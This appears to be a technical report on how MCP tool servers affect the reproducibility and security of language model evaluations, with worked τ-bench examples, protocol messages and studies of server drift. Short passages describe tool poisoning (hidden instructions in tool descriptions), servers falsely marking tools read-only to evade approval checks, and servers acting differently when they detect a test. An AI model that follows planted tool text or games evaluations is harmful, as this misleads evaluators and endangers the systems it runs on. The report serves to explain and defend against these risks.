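# External tool servers in language model evaluations: reproducibility and security risks

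## Evaluation harnesses, external tools and repeatable results

An evaluation harness is software that runs a language model through a set of test tasks, then scores and records the results. Companies use the scores to choose models, and governments use them to judge what new models can do. The simplest tests consist of a question and an answer, but many current tests also give the model tools, which are functions such as searching the web, running code or changing an order in a shop's database. Other software carries out these functions, and a program that offers them to a model is called a tool server. Harnesses mostly reach tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that programs use to list tools for language models and answer calls to them.

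Anyone can write a tool server, and evaluators often save work by using servers that other people wrote or operate. But a score that depends on someone else's server can change when the server changes, even if the model stays the same. A hostile server can also mislead the model or attack the computer that runs the test.

### Benchmark and harness

Strictly, a benchmark consists of the tasks, reference answers and scoring rules, and the harness is the software that runs the test, though people often use "benchmark" for both. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, a study of 57 harnesses, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the benchmark the "what" of evaluation and the harness the "how". They treat the quality of each as a separate problem, because a sound metric still gives unreliable numbers if the software around it is fragile.

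Researchers have long complained that models are sensitive to the evaluation set-up. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, which draws on three years of evaluation work, lists this sensitivity among the main obstacles to comparing results. It also presents lm-eval, a shared open-source harness that lets different groups run the same test in the same way. Shared software has helped, but in January 2026 the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

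Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness from the agent harness, or scaffold, which is the code that lets a model act over many steps. A score for "an agent" measures the model and its scaffold together. Below, "harness" alone means the evaluation harness.

### One task from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of customer-service conversations, with tasks set in an online shop and at an airline. In one shop task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Shop policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. To complete the task correctly, the model must tell her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves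 $41.64, then process the return.

A harness takes this task through six steps:

1. It loads the task and the shop's database, which holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders.
2. It prompts the model with the shop's policy, the list of available tools and the customer's opening message. A second language model plays the customer, working from an instruction that the tested model never sees.
3. The model replies with a message to the customer or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function. Here the decisive call names `return_delivered_order_items` and supplies an order number, an item number and a payment method.
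4. The harness runs the function, the database changes, and the harness adds the function's result to the conversation. The model reads the result and continues. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the customer ends the conversation.
5. The scorer compares the final database with the expected one, and checks that the model's messages contain both amounts. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product, so the model has to pass both.
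6. The harness logs the prompts, replies, tool calls, results and score.

The scorer doesn't check most of the steps the model takes. The model may look up as many records as it likes, provided that its only change to the database is the correct return. Anthropic similarly distinguishes the transcript, in which an agent may say it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. Scoring the outcome is quick and objective, but Yao and colleagues point out that a model could issue the return without asking the customer to confirm, against the shop's policy, and still get full marks.

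### Why a tool call needs other software

A language model produces text and cannot open a database or send a network request itself, so another program has to run any tool it uses. According to *Tool Basics*, in the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's open-source harness Inspect, the model generates a structured request with the function's parameters, and then Inspect calls the function and returns the result to the model. Even for the documentation's example, a tool that adds two numbers, the developer has to describe the tool's purpose and the type of each parameter, because the model has no other information to use when it writes the request.

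The model receives all its information about a tool as text. It gets the tool definition (name, description and parameters) before the call and the result afterwards, so whoever writes that text is in effect writing part of the prompt.

A little notation shows how far the influence goes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the full record of a run as a chain:

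C₁ + G₁ + R₁ + G₂ + R₂ + … + G_K + R_K

C₁ is the opening prompt, G₁ is what the model generates at step 1, R₁ is what the tools return at that step, and the plus signs join the pieces end to end. R₁ is in the model's context when it generates G₂ and stays there for the rest of the run, so one altered tool result can change every later decision. In the coding tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues studied, repeated runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few per cent of the text, and small early differences grew into different strategies.

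### Who controls the tool

τ-bench's return function ships with the benchmark as a piece of Python. The evaluator holds a copy of the code and of the database, and the same call on the same database always gives the same result. Few arrangements are as comfortable. The table compares it with others, using servers that appear in Inspect's *Model Context Protocol* documentation.

| Tool | Who controls the code | Who controls the data | Who keeps it running |
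|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in function, such as τ-bench's return tool | Evaluator, who holds a copy | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Built-in tool on the model provider's machines, such as Inspect's Code Execution | Model provider | Evaluator supplies the task; provider supplies the environment | Model provider |
| Local third-party server with local data, such as a Git server | Outside author writes it; evaluator runs a copy | Evaluator | Evaluator |
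| Local third-party server with outside data, such as a Google Maps server | Outside author writes it; evaluator runs a copy | Google | Evaluator and Google |
| Remote third-party server | Its operator | Its operator, or services behind it | Its operator |

Tools described as "built-in" or "local" can still depend on remote services. Inspect offers code execution as a standard tool, but the code runs on the model provider's infrastructure. The Google Maps server runs as a process on the evaluator's own machine, but it needs a key to Google's service. The documentation's sample question for this server asks where to find a good comic book store in London. The right answer can change as shops open and close, even if the evaluator keeps the local process the same.

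Evaluators also face a tradeoff between controlling a server's code and limiting their exposure to it. They can keep an exact copy of a local server's code, but that code runs on their own machine, with whatever access the machine allows. A remote server's code runs on someone else's computer, so evaluators cannot inspect it or prevent it from changing. In both cases, the model still receives text from the server.

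MCP made outside servers easy to add. Before it, developers often had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an application with a tool. David Soria Parra proposed a common protocol to Justin Spahr-Summers, a colleague at Anthropic, in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic released MCP as open source on 25 November that year. In December 2025 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 700 million downloads of MCP's development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, against more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure, since automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but usage has also grown. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) puts MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August at 98 times their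 January level. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* lists 78,140 servers on 5 December 2026. Ten of them account for about 65% of the installs it could measure, and it has no install figures for most of the rest.

### Three levels of repeatability

"Reproducible" has several meanings, and the differences matter when an evaluation uses a tool server. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) defines three levels in *Artifact Review and Badging*. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own result. Reproducibility means that an independent group gets the same result with the original authors' materials, and replicability means that an independent group gets it with materials it developed itself. ACM swapped the last two terms in 2020 to match usage in other sciences, so older papers may use them the other way round (ACM, *New Changes to Badging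 Terminology*, 2020).

Suppose a team reports that a certain model completes Mei Davis's return in 80% of attempts.

To *repeat* the result, the team runs the task again next week with the model, its settings, the prompts, the harness, the scorer, the tool definitions, the tools' code and the opening state of the database all unchanged. Official guidance covers much of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), from a group of ten members including the US, the UK and the European Union, asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all relevant settings, and to keep full logs. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical compression, which can materially change its abilities. However, the Network left tests of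 tool-using agents outside the document's scope, and its list has no entry for tool servers. An evaluator could therefore follow the guidance fully without recording anything about the server that supplied half the text in the conversation.

To *reproduce* the result, another team needs to obtain all of the same parts. This is easy with τ-bench because Yao and colleagues published the code and the data. It may be impossible with a remote server. The original team can share the server's address, but not the state the server was in on the day of the test. The new team may also need its own account, which may give access to different data.

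To *replicate* the result, another team deliberately writes its own shop, with a different database, return function and customers, and keeps only the model, the claim and the standard of success the same. If the model still completes about 80% of comparable returns, the finding was about the model. If it doesn't, the original figure may have depended on some peculiarity of the first shop's tools. Replication is therefore still possible when a live search server has changed too much for an exact rerun, provided that the original claim was about searching in general and not about that server at the time of the test.

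### Success once and success every time

None of these levels requires identical numbers. ACM's full definitions require the same measurement "with stated precision", and measurements of language models are less precise than many published scores suggest.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word) and ran every combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Under identical settings, the gap between a combination's best and worst run was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help. At that setting, one model, Qwen3-32B, scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. Providers process many requests in batches,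 and tiny numerical differences between batches can change which word the model chooses.

Two measures describe this kind of variation. Pass@1 is the probability that a model succeeds on a single attempt. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the probability that it succeeds on all of k attempts. (The similar-looking pass@k is the probability of *at least one* success in k attempts, and it rises with k while pass^k falls.) If a model succeeds on c of n attempts at a task, the estimates for that task are:

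pass@1 = c / n

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark score is the average over its tasks. If the model completes the bottle return in 8 of 10 attempts, its pass@1 is 80%. There are 56 ways to pick three of the eight successes and 120 ways to pick any three of the ten attempts, so pass^3, the estimated chance that three attempts in a row all succeed, is 56/120, or about 47%.

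The two measures can differ widely. Pass@1 is 50% both for a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, and for a model with an even chance on every task, but pass^5 is 50% for the first and about 3% for the second. Real agents fall in between. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold, for example, had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5% in tests by Bjarnason and colleagues. Pass^5 probably matters more to a shop that handles thousands of returns a day.

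Both measures are valid only if the attempts are independent tries at the same task under the same conditions, and outside servers can change those conditions. τ-bench keeps them fixed by design, because the database starts in the same state each time and only the two language models vary. If a remote server updates its data after the fifth of ten attempts, the last five are tries at a different task, and the average over all ten does not measure performance on either one. More runs reduce random error but do not remove a shift caused by the server.

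### The two questions

An evaluator who connects an outside server therefore has two things to establish before the number at the end is worth much.

Tool errors can make a score a poor measure of the model. τ-bench bases its score on the final database and the model's messages. If the return function had timed out, the database would be wrong and the model would get a zero, just as if it had misread the policy. Errors can also raise the score, for instance when a search tool returns the benchmark's published answers. Cutting off every outside service would prevent much of this, but people who deploy the model will connect it to live services, and a test without them may be a poor predictor of how it will behave there.

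External tool servers can put the operator of an evaluation at risk. A harness typically holds unpublished test questions, keys to paid services and access to the machines it runs on. A local server executes code in the same environment. A remote server sends text to a model that may be able to read files and run commands, and that text can do damage if the model follows instructions in it.

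## How a harness connects a tool server to a model

MCP, whose current version dates from 28 July 2026, specifies the messages that pass between a program, such as an evaluation harness, and a tool server. The program decides how to present the tools to the model and what the model reads after a call. Two harnesses connected to the same server can therefore give the model different text. To explain a score, an evaluator has to know both what the server sent and what the harness did with it.

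### Host, client and server

MCP defines three roles. The host is the application that runs the model. In an evaluation, this is the harness. The server offers the tools, either from a local process or over a network. The client is a part of the host that communicates with exactly one server, so a harness that uses a shop server and a map server runs two clients.

Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the full history and sends each server only what a call needs. If Mei Davis's shop ran on an MCP server, that server would receive an order number, an item number and a payment method, but not her messages.

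The model has no such limits, because the host collects text from all its clients in one context. The model can copy something it read from the map server into a call to the shop server. Information then crosses between the servers even though both clients followed the rules.

### One call, message by message

Suppose τ-bench's shop offered its return function through an MCP server. The harness and the server would exchange messages in JSON, a text format for structured data. The examples below use made-up order and item numbers and omit a block of metadata that accompanies every request. The symbol ◀ marks text that the server writes and the model normally reads.

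The client can start with a `server/discover` request. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) specifies that the reply contains the protocol versions the server supports, its capabilities, the name and version of its software, and an optional `instructions` field with free text about how to use the server. The client may put this text into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's context. Because both the request and the use of the text are optional, one harness may open its prompt with text by the server's author while another never fetches it.

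The client then sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its tool definitions:

```
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "return_delivered_order_items",              ◀
      "title": "Return items",
      "description": "Return items from a delivered order.
                      Ask the customer to confirm first.", ◀
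      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "order_id": { "type": "string",
                        "description": "Order number" },   ◀
          "item_id":  { "type": "string" },                ◀
          "payment_method": { "type": "string" }           ◀
        },
        "required": ["order_id", "item_id", "payment_method"]  ◀
      },
      "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false }
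    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  } }
```

The harness converts each tool definition into the format that the model's provider expects and sends it with the prompt. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most of this step to the host, and the model may not see a tool's original name. If two servers both offer a tool called `search`, the MCP specification recommends that clients tell them apart, perhaps by adding a prefix for each server. The coding agent Antigravity has its model call MCP tools through a single function, `call_mcp_tool`, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect.

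When the model calls the tool, the client forwards the request:

```
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "return_delivered_order_items",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "#W0000001",
                   "item_id": "1000000001",
                   "payment_method": "credit_card_1" } } }
```

The server runs the function and replies:

```
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
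  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text",
      "text": "Return requested. Refund: $54.04." }],      ◀
    "isError": false } }
```

A tool result's `content` field can hold images, audio, files and links as well as text, and a server can return the same information a second time, for programs, in a field called `structuredContent`. The two versions can differ. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, a server returns two user records. The structured version includes each user's ID number, but the text version gives only the names and email addresses. A model that reads only the text could not use the ID in its next call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap says that the double format has confused developers and led to diverging implementations, and that a redesign is planned.

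The harness can also alter a result on its way to the model. Inspect truncates tool results that exceed a set size, and until September 2026 it converted image results to text before passing them to agents in a sandbox. A log of the server's reply would not show either change.

If a server needs more information to finish a call, such as a user name, it can return a request for input, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. In a chat application, the user would answer. Most evaluations run unattended, so the harness needs a rule for answering or declining, and that rule becomes part of the test. The specification also recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call. An evaluator has to replace that person with a policy or omit the approval step, and this choice also becomes part of the test.

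### The fields of a tool definition

| Field | Content | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Identifier, which should be unique within the server | The model writes it to choose the tool |
| `title` | Optional readable name | The host displays it to people |
| `description` | What the tool does | The model uses it to decide when and how to call the tool |
| `icons` | Optional images | The host displays them |
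| `inputSchema` | Parameters, their types and which ones the tool requires | The model fills them in; the server checks them |
| `outputSchema` | Optional structure of the result | The client checks results against it; it can also help the model read them |
| `annotations` | Optional hints about the tool's behaviour | The client can use them to decide which calls need approval |

The model reads a tool's `description` field and its schema, which includes each parameter's name, type and description. A server's author can influence the model through any of this text, and a hostile author can hide instructions in it, which is called tool poisoning.

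Annotations are meant for the client. According to *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), they describe whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool reaches outside its local environment. A harness could use this information to approve read-only calls automatically, or to safely repeat a call after a timeout if a second call would have no further effect.

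The server supplies its own annotations, so the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. If a harness approves every tool marked read-only, a hostile server can avoid the check by marking all its tools that way. Honest mistakes can also do harm, since a tool wrongly marked as safe to repeat might issue Mei Davis's refund twice. Even accurate annotations describe only one tool each. Hungerford and colleagues point out in the same Model Context Protocol (2026) post that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session.

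### Protocol errors and tool execution errors

A call can fail in two ways. A protocol error means that the request was malformed, that it named an unknown tool or that the server itself failed. A tool execution error means that the server accepted the request but the tool could not do the job, for instance because an outside service was down, a date had the wrong format or the shop's rules forbade the return. The two look different in JSON:

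```
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3,
  "error": { "code": -32602,
             "message": "Unknown tool: return_item" } }    ◀ if passed on

{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 4,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text",
      "text": "Item 1000000001 is not in this order." }],  ◀
    "isError": true } }
```

Under the specification, clients *should* give tool execution errors to the model, because it can often correct its request and try again. They *may* also give it protocol errors, which it is less likely to be able to fix. Suppose a model misspells a tool's name, which causes a protocol error. One harness shows the model the error, and it succeeds on the second attempt. Another harness ends the task. The same model then gets different scores, even though both harnesses conform to MCP.

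The server's author can also influence whether an error message reaches the model. If the shop's database goes down, one author might report a server error, which is a protocol error and may never reach the model. Another might report a failed call to an outside service, which is a tool execution error.

### What changed in July 2026

Before July, a client and server began with a handshake, in which they agreed on a protocol version and exchanged their capabilities. The server had to remember the result for as long as the connection lasted. Hefner and Roth objected that this made large services hard to run. An operator with many copies of a server had to send each client to the same copy every time, and if that copy crashed, the client had to start again.

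The July version removed the handshake and the protocol's sessions. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a server doesn't support that version, it returns a list of the versions it supports, and the client retries with one of them.

This makes servers more reliable, which helps evaluators, but it also means that different machines may answer two consecutive calls in the same task. If the operator is halfway through installing an update, those machines may be running different code. The replies might contain evidence of this, because servers should now identify themselves in every result, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. However, a server reports its own version number, and its author may forget to change it. A client that gives its name with every request also tells the server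 which harness is calling, so a server could behave differently during a test.

**State handles.** Some tools depend on state from earlier calls. Under the July version, the server should return an identifier, or handle, and the model should include it in later calls. In the specification's example, `create_basket` returns the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model passes to `add_item`. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement describes this as an improvement on hidden session state, since the model can see the handle and use it with several tools.

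Visible handles also help evaluators, because the transcript now shows which basket each call used. But the model can copy a handle incorrectly or confuse two baskets, so the test now also measures how well the model does some of the bookkeeping that the connection used to do. Handles can outlast the connection, so the server's author has to decide when they expire. For servers without user accounts, the specification recommends long random handles, which make the text of each run slightly different even if everything else is identical.

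**Tool lists.** A server is no longer allowed to vary its list of tools by connection or change it as a side effect of another request. It can't, for example, reveal an administrator's tool only after the model has called a login tool. Two harnesses that connect at the same moment with the same credentials should therefore receive the same list. The list can still change over time, and it can still depend on the credentials, so a second laboratory with its own account could see different tools.

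Servers should also return their tools in a consistent order. The official reason is efficiency, since model providers can reuse earlier computation when a prompt begins with the same text, and a reordered list would prevent that. Reordering the list also changes the prompt, which makes an evaluation harder to repeat. Consistent ordering is only a recommendation, so a harness can sort the tools itself to make sure the order stays the same.

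### Why a cache lifetime is not a version identifier

The July version added two fields to the list of tools, `ttlMs` and `cacheScope`, which appear at the end of the first example above. They specify how long clients can keep a copy of the list and who may share it.

McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, proposed them because clients had no way to judge how stable a list was. Servers could notify clients of changes, but this required a connection that stayed open, which many clients and servers found hard to support. Now the server gives a lifetime in milliseconds, and the client considers its copy fresh as long as

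now < t_received + ttlMs

where t_received is the time at which the client received the list. With a `ttlMs` of 300,000, a list that arrives at 12:00 is fresh until 12:05. A `cacheScope` of "public" means that a shared cache may give the same copy to any user, while "private" restricts it to the user or credentials that requested it.

McCaffrey describes the lifetime as an estimate, so the server's tools may change before the list expires. If the list expires at 12:05 and the server changes its tools at 12:01, a client that relies on its copy will not detect the change until 12:05, unless it has subscribed to notifications or a call fails unexpectedly. If the server goes down, the client may keep using the old list past 12:05.

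The lifetime in `ttlMs` also doesn't identify the contents of the tool list. A server can replace every tool while keeping a `ttlMs` of 300,000, or change the lifetime without touching the tools. The official PHP development kit, described in Model Context Protocol's *Caching*, defaults to a lifetime of 0 and a scope of "private", so unrelated servers that keep the defaults will send identical values.

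A server can split a long list of tools into pages, each with its own lifetime, and MCP does not guarantee that the pages come from the same version of the list. If the tools change between two requests, the client may receive some tools twice and miss others. A client that needs a consistent copy should start again from the first page, although the server could change the list again during that attempt.

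The lifetime applies only to the tool definitions, not to the code behind them. The shop could change how its return function calculates refunds without changing the function's name, description or parameters. The list and its lifetime would stay the same, but the model would get a different answer.

Caching can make it harder to tell when a server's tools changed. The official Python client for the Model Context Protocol has a cache on by default, according to its documentation, and answers repeated requests from the stored copy without contacting the server. Suppose an evaluation runs for eight hours and the cached tool list expires after one hour. The client might fetch the list eight times, and a change to the tools would take effect at one of those fetches, partway through the benchmark and up to an hour after the server changed. An evaluator can detect the change by saving each list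 with its arrival time and comparing the copies.

MCP may eventually offer something closer to a version identifier. The roadmap, last updated on 16 November 2026, includes support for ETags, which are labels that web servers attach to a version of a response so that a client can tell whether it has changed. The maintainers want to use them to version results, "in particular tool calls", which the current cache fields do not cover. The server would still assign the label itself, and an ETag could show that a result had changed, but it would not explain why or recover the earlier result.

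The next version of the protocol is due on 30 March 2027, after the maintainers dropped an earlier target of December 2026. They describe the roadmap as current thinking, not a commitment, so ETags may come later or not at all. The roadmap also includes "progressive discovery", in which a client would find tools as it needed them instead of all at once, saving space in the model's context. This could make evaluations harder to compare, because two runs of the same task could show the model different sets of tools, depending on what it looked for first.

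### Where Inspect runs the server

One example is Inspect, a widely applicable harness with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI. It can connect to an MCP server in several ways, which differ mainly in where the server runs.

| Connection | Where the server runs | What the evaluator provides |
|---|---|---|
| Local: `mcp_server_stdio()` | On the same machine as Inspect, beside the harness | A command to start it, and any keys it needs |
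| Remote: `mcp_server_sse()` or `mcp_server_http()` | At a web address, usually on another organisation's machine | The address and any credentials |
| Sandbox: `mcp_server_sandbox()` | In an isolated container | A container image with the server installed |

Local and sandboxed servers both communicate through standard input and output, the basic text channels of any command-line program, but sandboxed servers run inside a container. Inspect's documentation recommends a sandbox for tools that work with files, run code or use Git. Where the server runs also affects the result, because a file server running beside the harness can access the evaluator's files, while the same server in a container can access only the container's files.

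Inspect's documentation describes `mcp_server_sse()` for connecting to remote servers. This function uses a transport that was formally deprecated in the July version of MCP, with at least a year for developers to move to its replacement, Streamable HTTP. Inspect also has the newer `mcp_server_http()`, which its release notes mention in August.

It is less clear whether Inspect supports the July protocol itself. The protocol was released with new development kits, and version 2.0 of the Python package `mcp` changed the interface so much that all of Inspect's MCP connections stopped working with it. Inspect 0.3.252 fixed this on 4 August 2026. The July protocol is not mentioned in any release notes from then until the end of October, so Inspect's support for the package does not show which protocol version it uses with a given server. An evaluator can check the version in the requests if the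 harness has saved them.

Other updates changed how the same test would run:

- Since 2 September, Inspect has asked the server for its tools each time it needs them. Previously, it could give one task's tools to another task when they shared a connection object. If Inspect uses the Python client's default cache, however, the "fresh" list may still be a stored copy.
- Since 16 September, sandboxed MCP servers have run as the container's ordinary user. Before that they always ran as root, the account with full access, so a tool that could once read a protected file may now return an error.
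- Since 6 October, Inspect has refused to let a model provider call a remote server directly if the evaluator has set an approval policy. The provider would otherwise run the tools without asking for approval.

An evaluator who upgraded Inspect between two runs could thus see a different score with the same model and the same server.

Inspect's connections also determine how long a server retains information. Some servers hold information in their own process, such as facts saved for the model. Inspect's standard agent keeps one connection open for the whole task, so the facts remain available between calls. Since the September update, sub-agents have opened their own connections to local servers, so they may not find what the main agent stored.

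OpenAI's Agents SDK is a useful comparison, although it is a library for building agents and not an evaluation harness. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists three kinds of server: local processes that use standard input and output, servers that use Streamable HTTP, and "hosted" servers, which OpenAI's systems call on the model's behalf. The HTTP servers can be local or remote, so the transport alone is not enough to determine where a server runs. The developer's program depends on OpenAI for a record of calls to hosted servers. None of the three kinds is equivalent to Inspect's sandbox connection, so developers who want that isolation have to arrange it themselves.

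### A start command without a version

To start the Google Maps server, Inspect's documentation gives this command, split into its parts:

```
command = "npx"
args    = ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-google-maps"]
```

`npx` is a program that runs packages from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript software, and `-y` skips the confirmation prompt before a package is installed. Because the command doesn't include a version number, `npx` uses a copy that is already on the machine or, if there isn't one, downloads the current release. Two evaluators who type the same command on the same day can therefore run different code, and so can one evaluator who moves to a new machine. If a log saves only the command, readers can't tell from it which version ran.

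None of the `npx -y` examples on the page specifies a version. The format comes from Claude Desktop, a chat application whose configuration style most server authors follow in their instructions, so Inspect users only have to copy the relevant part. Someone who wants maps in a chat application probably wants the latest release, but an evaluator repeating last month's test needs the release used then. Adding an exact version number after the package's name would pin the server's own code.

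The examples also give the model every tool the server offers, which is seven for Google Maps. Evaluators can restrict this by listing the tools they want or by using a pattern such as `*_geocode`, which matches any name with that ending. Only a list of exact names prevents a new release of the server from adding tools to the prompt, because a pattern also lets in any new tool whose name matches.

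Inspect's sandbox example is more stable, though it doesn't name a version either. It installs a file server while building the container image, so every run from that image uses the same copy, even without an internet connection. But the build instructions use the current release of the server and the default version of Inspect's base image. Another team gets the original code if it receives the finished image, but may get a different server if it rebuilds the image from the instructions six months later.

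## How tool servers change or disappear between runs

Tool drift is any change in a tool's definition, behaviour or availability between two evaluation runs. It can happen on the evaluator's own machine if the command that starts the server does not specify a version, and the operator of a remote server can cause it at any time. Evaluators had this problem before MCP existed, when their benchmarks called ordinary web services.

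### ToolBench's unstable web APIs

ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark, had models call thousands of real web APIs, which programs use to request data or actions from online services. Months after its release, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the test in *StableToolBench*, using the same model versions and settings. They tested two models with two search strategies each, and all four combinations scored lower than the ToolBench paper had reported.

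Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to the APIs, and only 44.4% succeeded. Most of the others failed because the API was unavailable, and some because the benchmark's key no longer gave access. Badly processed local documentation also caused errors, so drift does not explain all the failures. To test whether unavailable tools lower scores, they disabled 10%, 20% and 50% of the working tools, and performance fell substantially.

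ToolBench's use of GPT-3.5 to judge answers was a second source of instability. Three repeats of one method gave pass rates of 46.5%, 50.5% and 55.0%, so some of the gap between the published and repeated scores may be noise from the judge. Still, a second team reported in *SEAL* (2024) that ToolBench was "highly unstable", with many APIs returning inconsistent responses. Guo and colleagues eventually replaced the live services with stored and simulated responses.

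MCP standardizes the format of messages, but an operator can still shut a server down, and an author can still rewrite a tool. *LiveMCPBench* (2025), a benchmark built on MCP servers, nevertheless presents the protocol as a stable interface that overcomes the instability of APIs.

### What a saved tool list can reveal

A harness can catch many changes by saving the server's reply to `tools/list` on every run and comparing it with the previous reply. The examples below use τ-bench's shop, again supposing it ran on an MCP server.

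| Kind of drift | Example | Can the harness detect it from `tools/list`? |
|---|---|---|
| Server gone | The shop's address stops responding | Yes, because the request fails, unless the harness reads a stored copy |
| Tool added or removed | The shop adds a `cancel_return` tool | Yes |
| Parameter changed | `item_id` becomes `product_id` | Yes |
| Description reworded | "Ask the customer to confirm first" disappears | Yes |
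| Behaviour changed under an unchanged definition | The return function starts to deduct postage from refunds | No |

The comparison has to cover the full text of every definition. A harness that compares only tool names would miss the deletion of the instruction to ask for confirmation, and that deletion could easily change what the model does. A renamed tool will look like one removal and one addition, so someone has to read both definitions to see that they describe the same function.

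Comparing the full tool lists from two runs does not catch every change. The list does not include the server's optional `instructions` text, so the harness also has to save the reply to `server/discover`. A server can also return a complete list while the service behind its tools is down, because listing a tool does not run it.

An evaluator who did not save a server's tool definitions can't look them up later in the official MCP registry, the public directory of servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the registry's entire contents in August 2026, covering 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. None of the records contained tool definitions, because the registry has no field for them.

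The registry records each server's description, software packages and remote addresses. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed at least one of these. Kraishan classes 40.6% as having changed silently, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. This is less alarming than it may sound, because by far the most common change was a rewritten description, which summarises the server in the directory and is separate from the tool descriptions that a model reads.

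In a rarer change that matters more to evaluators, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their names but moved their remote addresses to different hosts. Kraishan notes that most of these moves were probably routine, but a hostile operator could do the same. The new host might offer the same tool list, so a harness should save the address it actually reached as well as the server's name.

### Different behaviour behind the same definition

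Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, compared real releases of several MCP servers by sending the same call to an old and a new version. Two of their cases show why a saved tool list is not enough:

- **Git server.** Versions 2025.11.25 and 2025.12.18 of the reference server for Git, a version-control program, have the same relevant definition. The older version treats a certain argument as a command-line option and creates a file. The newer one rejects the call. Kim and Kang got this result in all three paired runs.
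- **DBHub.** Version 0.22.2 of this database server could change a database even in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 refuses the same call with an error, as it did in all five runs.

Both updates are drift for an evaluator, because the same call gives the model a different result before and after the update. This is true even though the updates made the servers safer and users would want them.

If a model creates a repository through GitHub's MCP server without setting the `private` parameter, version 1.3.0 makes it public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. The tool's definition changed along with the default, so comparing the two versions' tool lists would reveal the update. Setting `private: true` produced a private repository in both versions, so a model that fills in optional parameters would be less exposed to this kind of change.

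A harness has to call a tool to find out whether its behaviour has changed. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026), a benchmark that uses 121 servers, keeps a reference solution for each task and periodically reruns it on the live servers. If the solution no longer has the same effects, the task is flagged. This can catch changes that `tools/list` misses, but only in the calls that the reference solution makes. It also can't show by itself why an effect changed. Because 88% of the tasks read live data, a failed check may mean that the data changed while the code stayed the same.

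### How often servers fail

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed field study in *MCPEvol-Bench*. They found 1,869 remote servers on Smithery, a hosting platform for MCP servers, and tested each address once a week for twelve weeks. The share of servers that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the last.

The share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% at the first check to 52.0% in week 12, a drop of 20.7 percentage points, or about 28% in relative terms. The paper's introduction misleadingly describes this as "20.7% of remote servers unavailable", but 48.0% were failing by week 12.

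Losses on this scale add up quickly when a task needs several servers. Suppose a task uses four servers that all work in week 1. If each has a 52.0/72.7 chance of still working in week 12, and they fail independently, the chance that all four still work is

(52.0 / 72.7)⁴ ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. This is a rough estimate, since servers on one platform can fail together and a failed server can recover. But four is a realistic number: the tasks that Liu and colleagues built for their own benchmark use 3.76 servers on average.

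It is less clear why the servers failed. The main errors were "Bad Request" (18.9%) and "Internal Server Error" (16.7%), and Liu and colleagues attribute both to compatibility problems that arose as the servers changed. This may explain many of the failures, but "Bad Request" only means that a server rejected what the client sent, so some of these servers may have worked for a client with different settings. An evaluator whose harness sends the rejected request still can't use the server.

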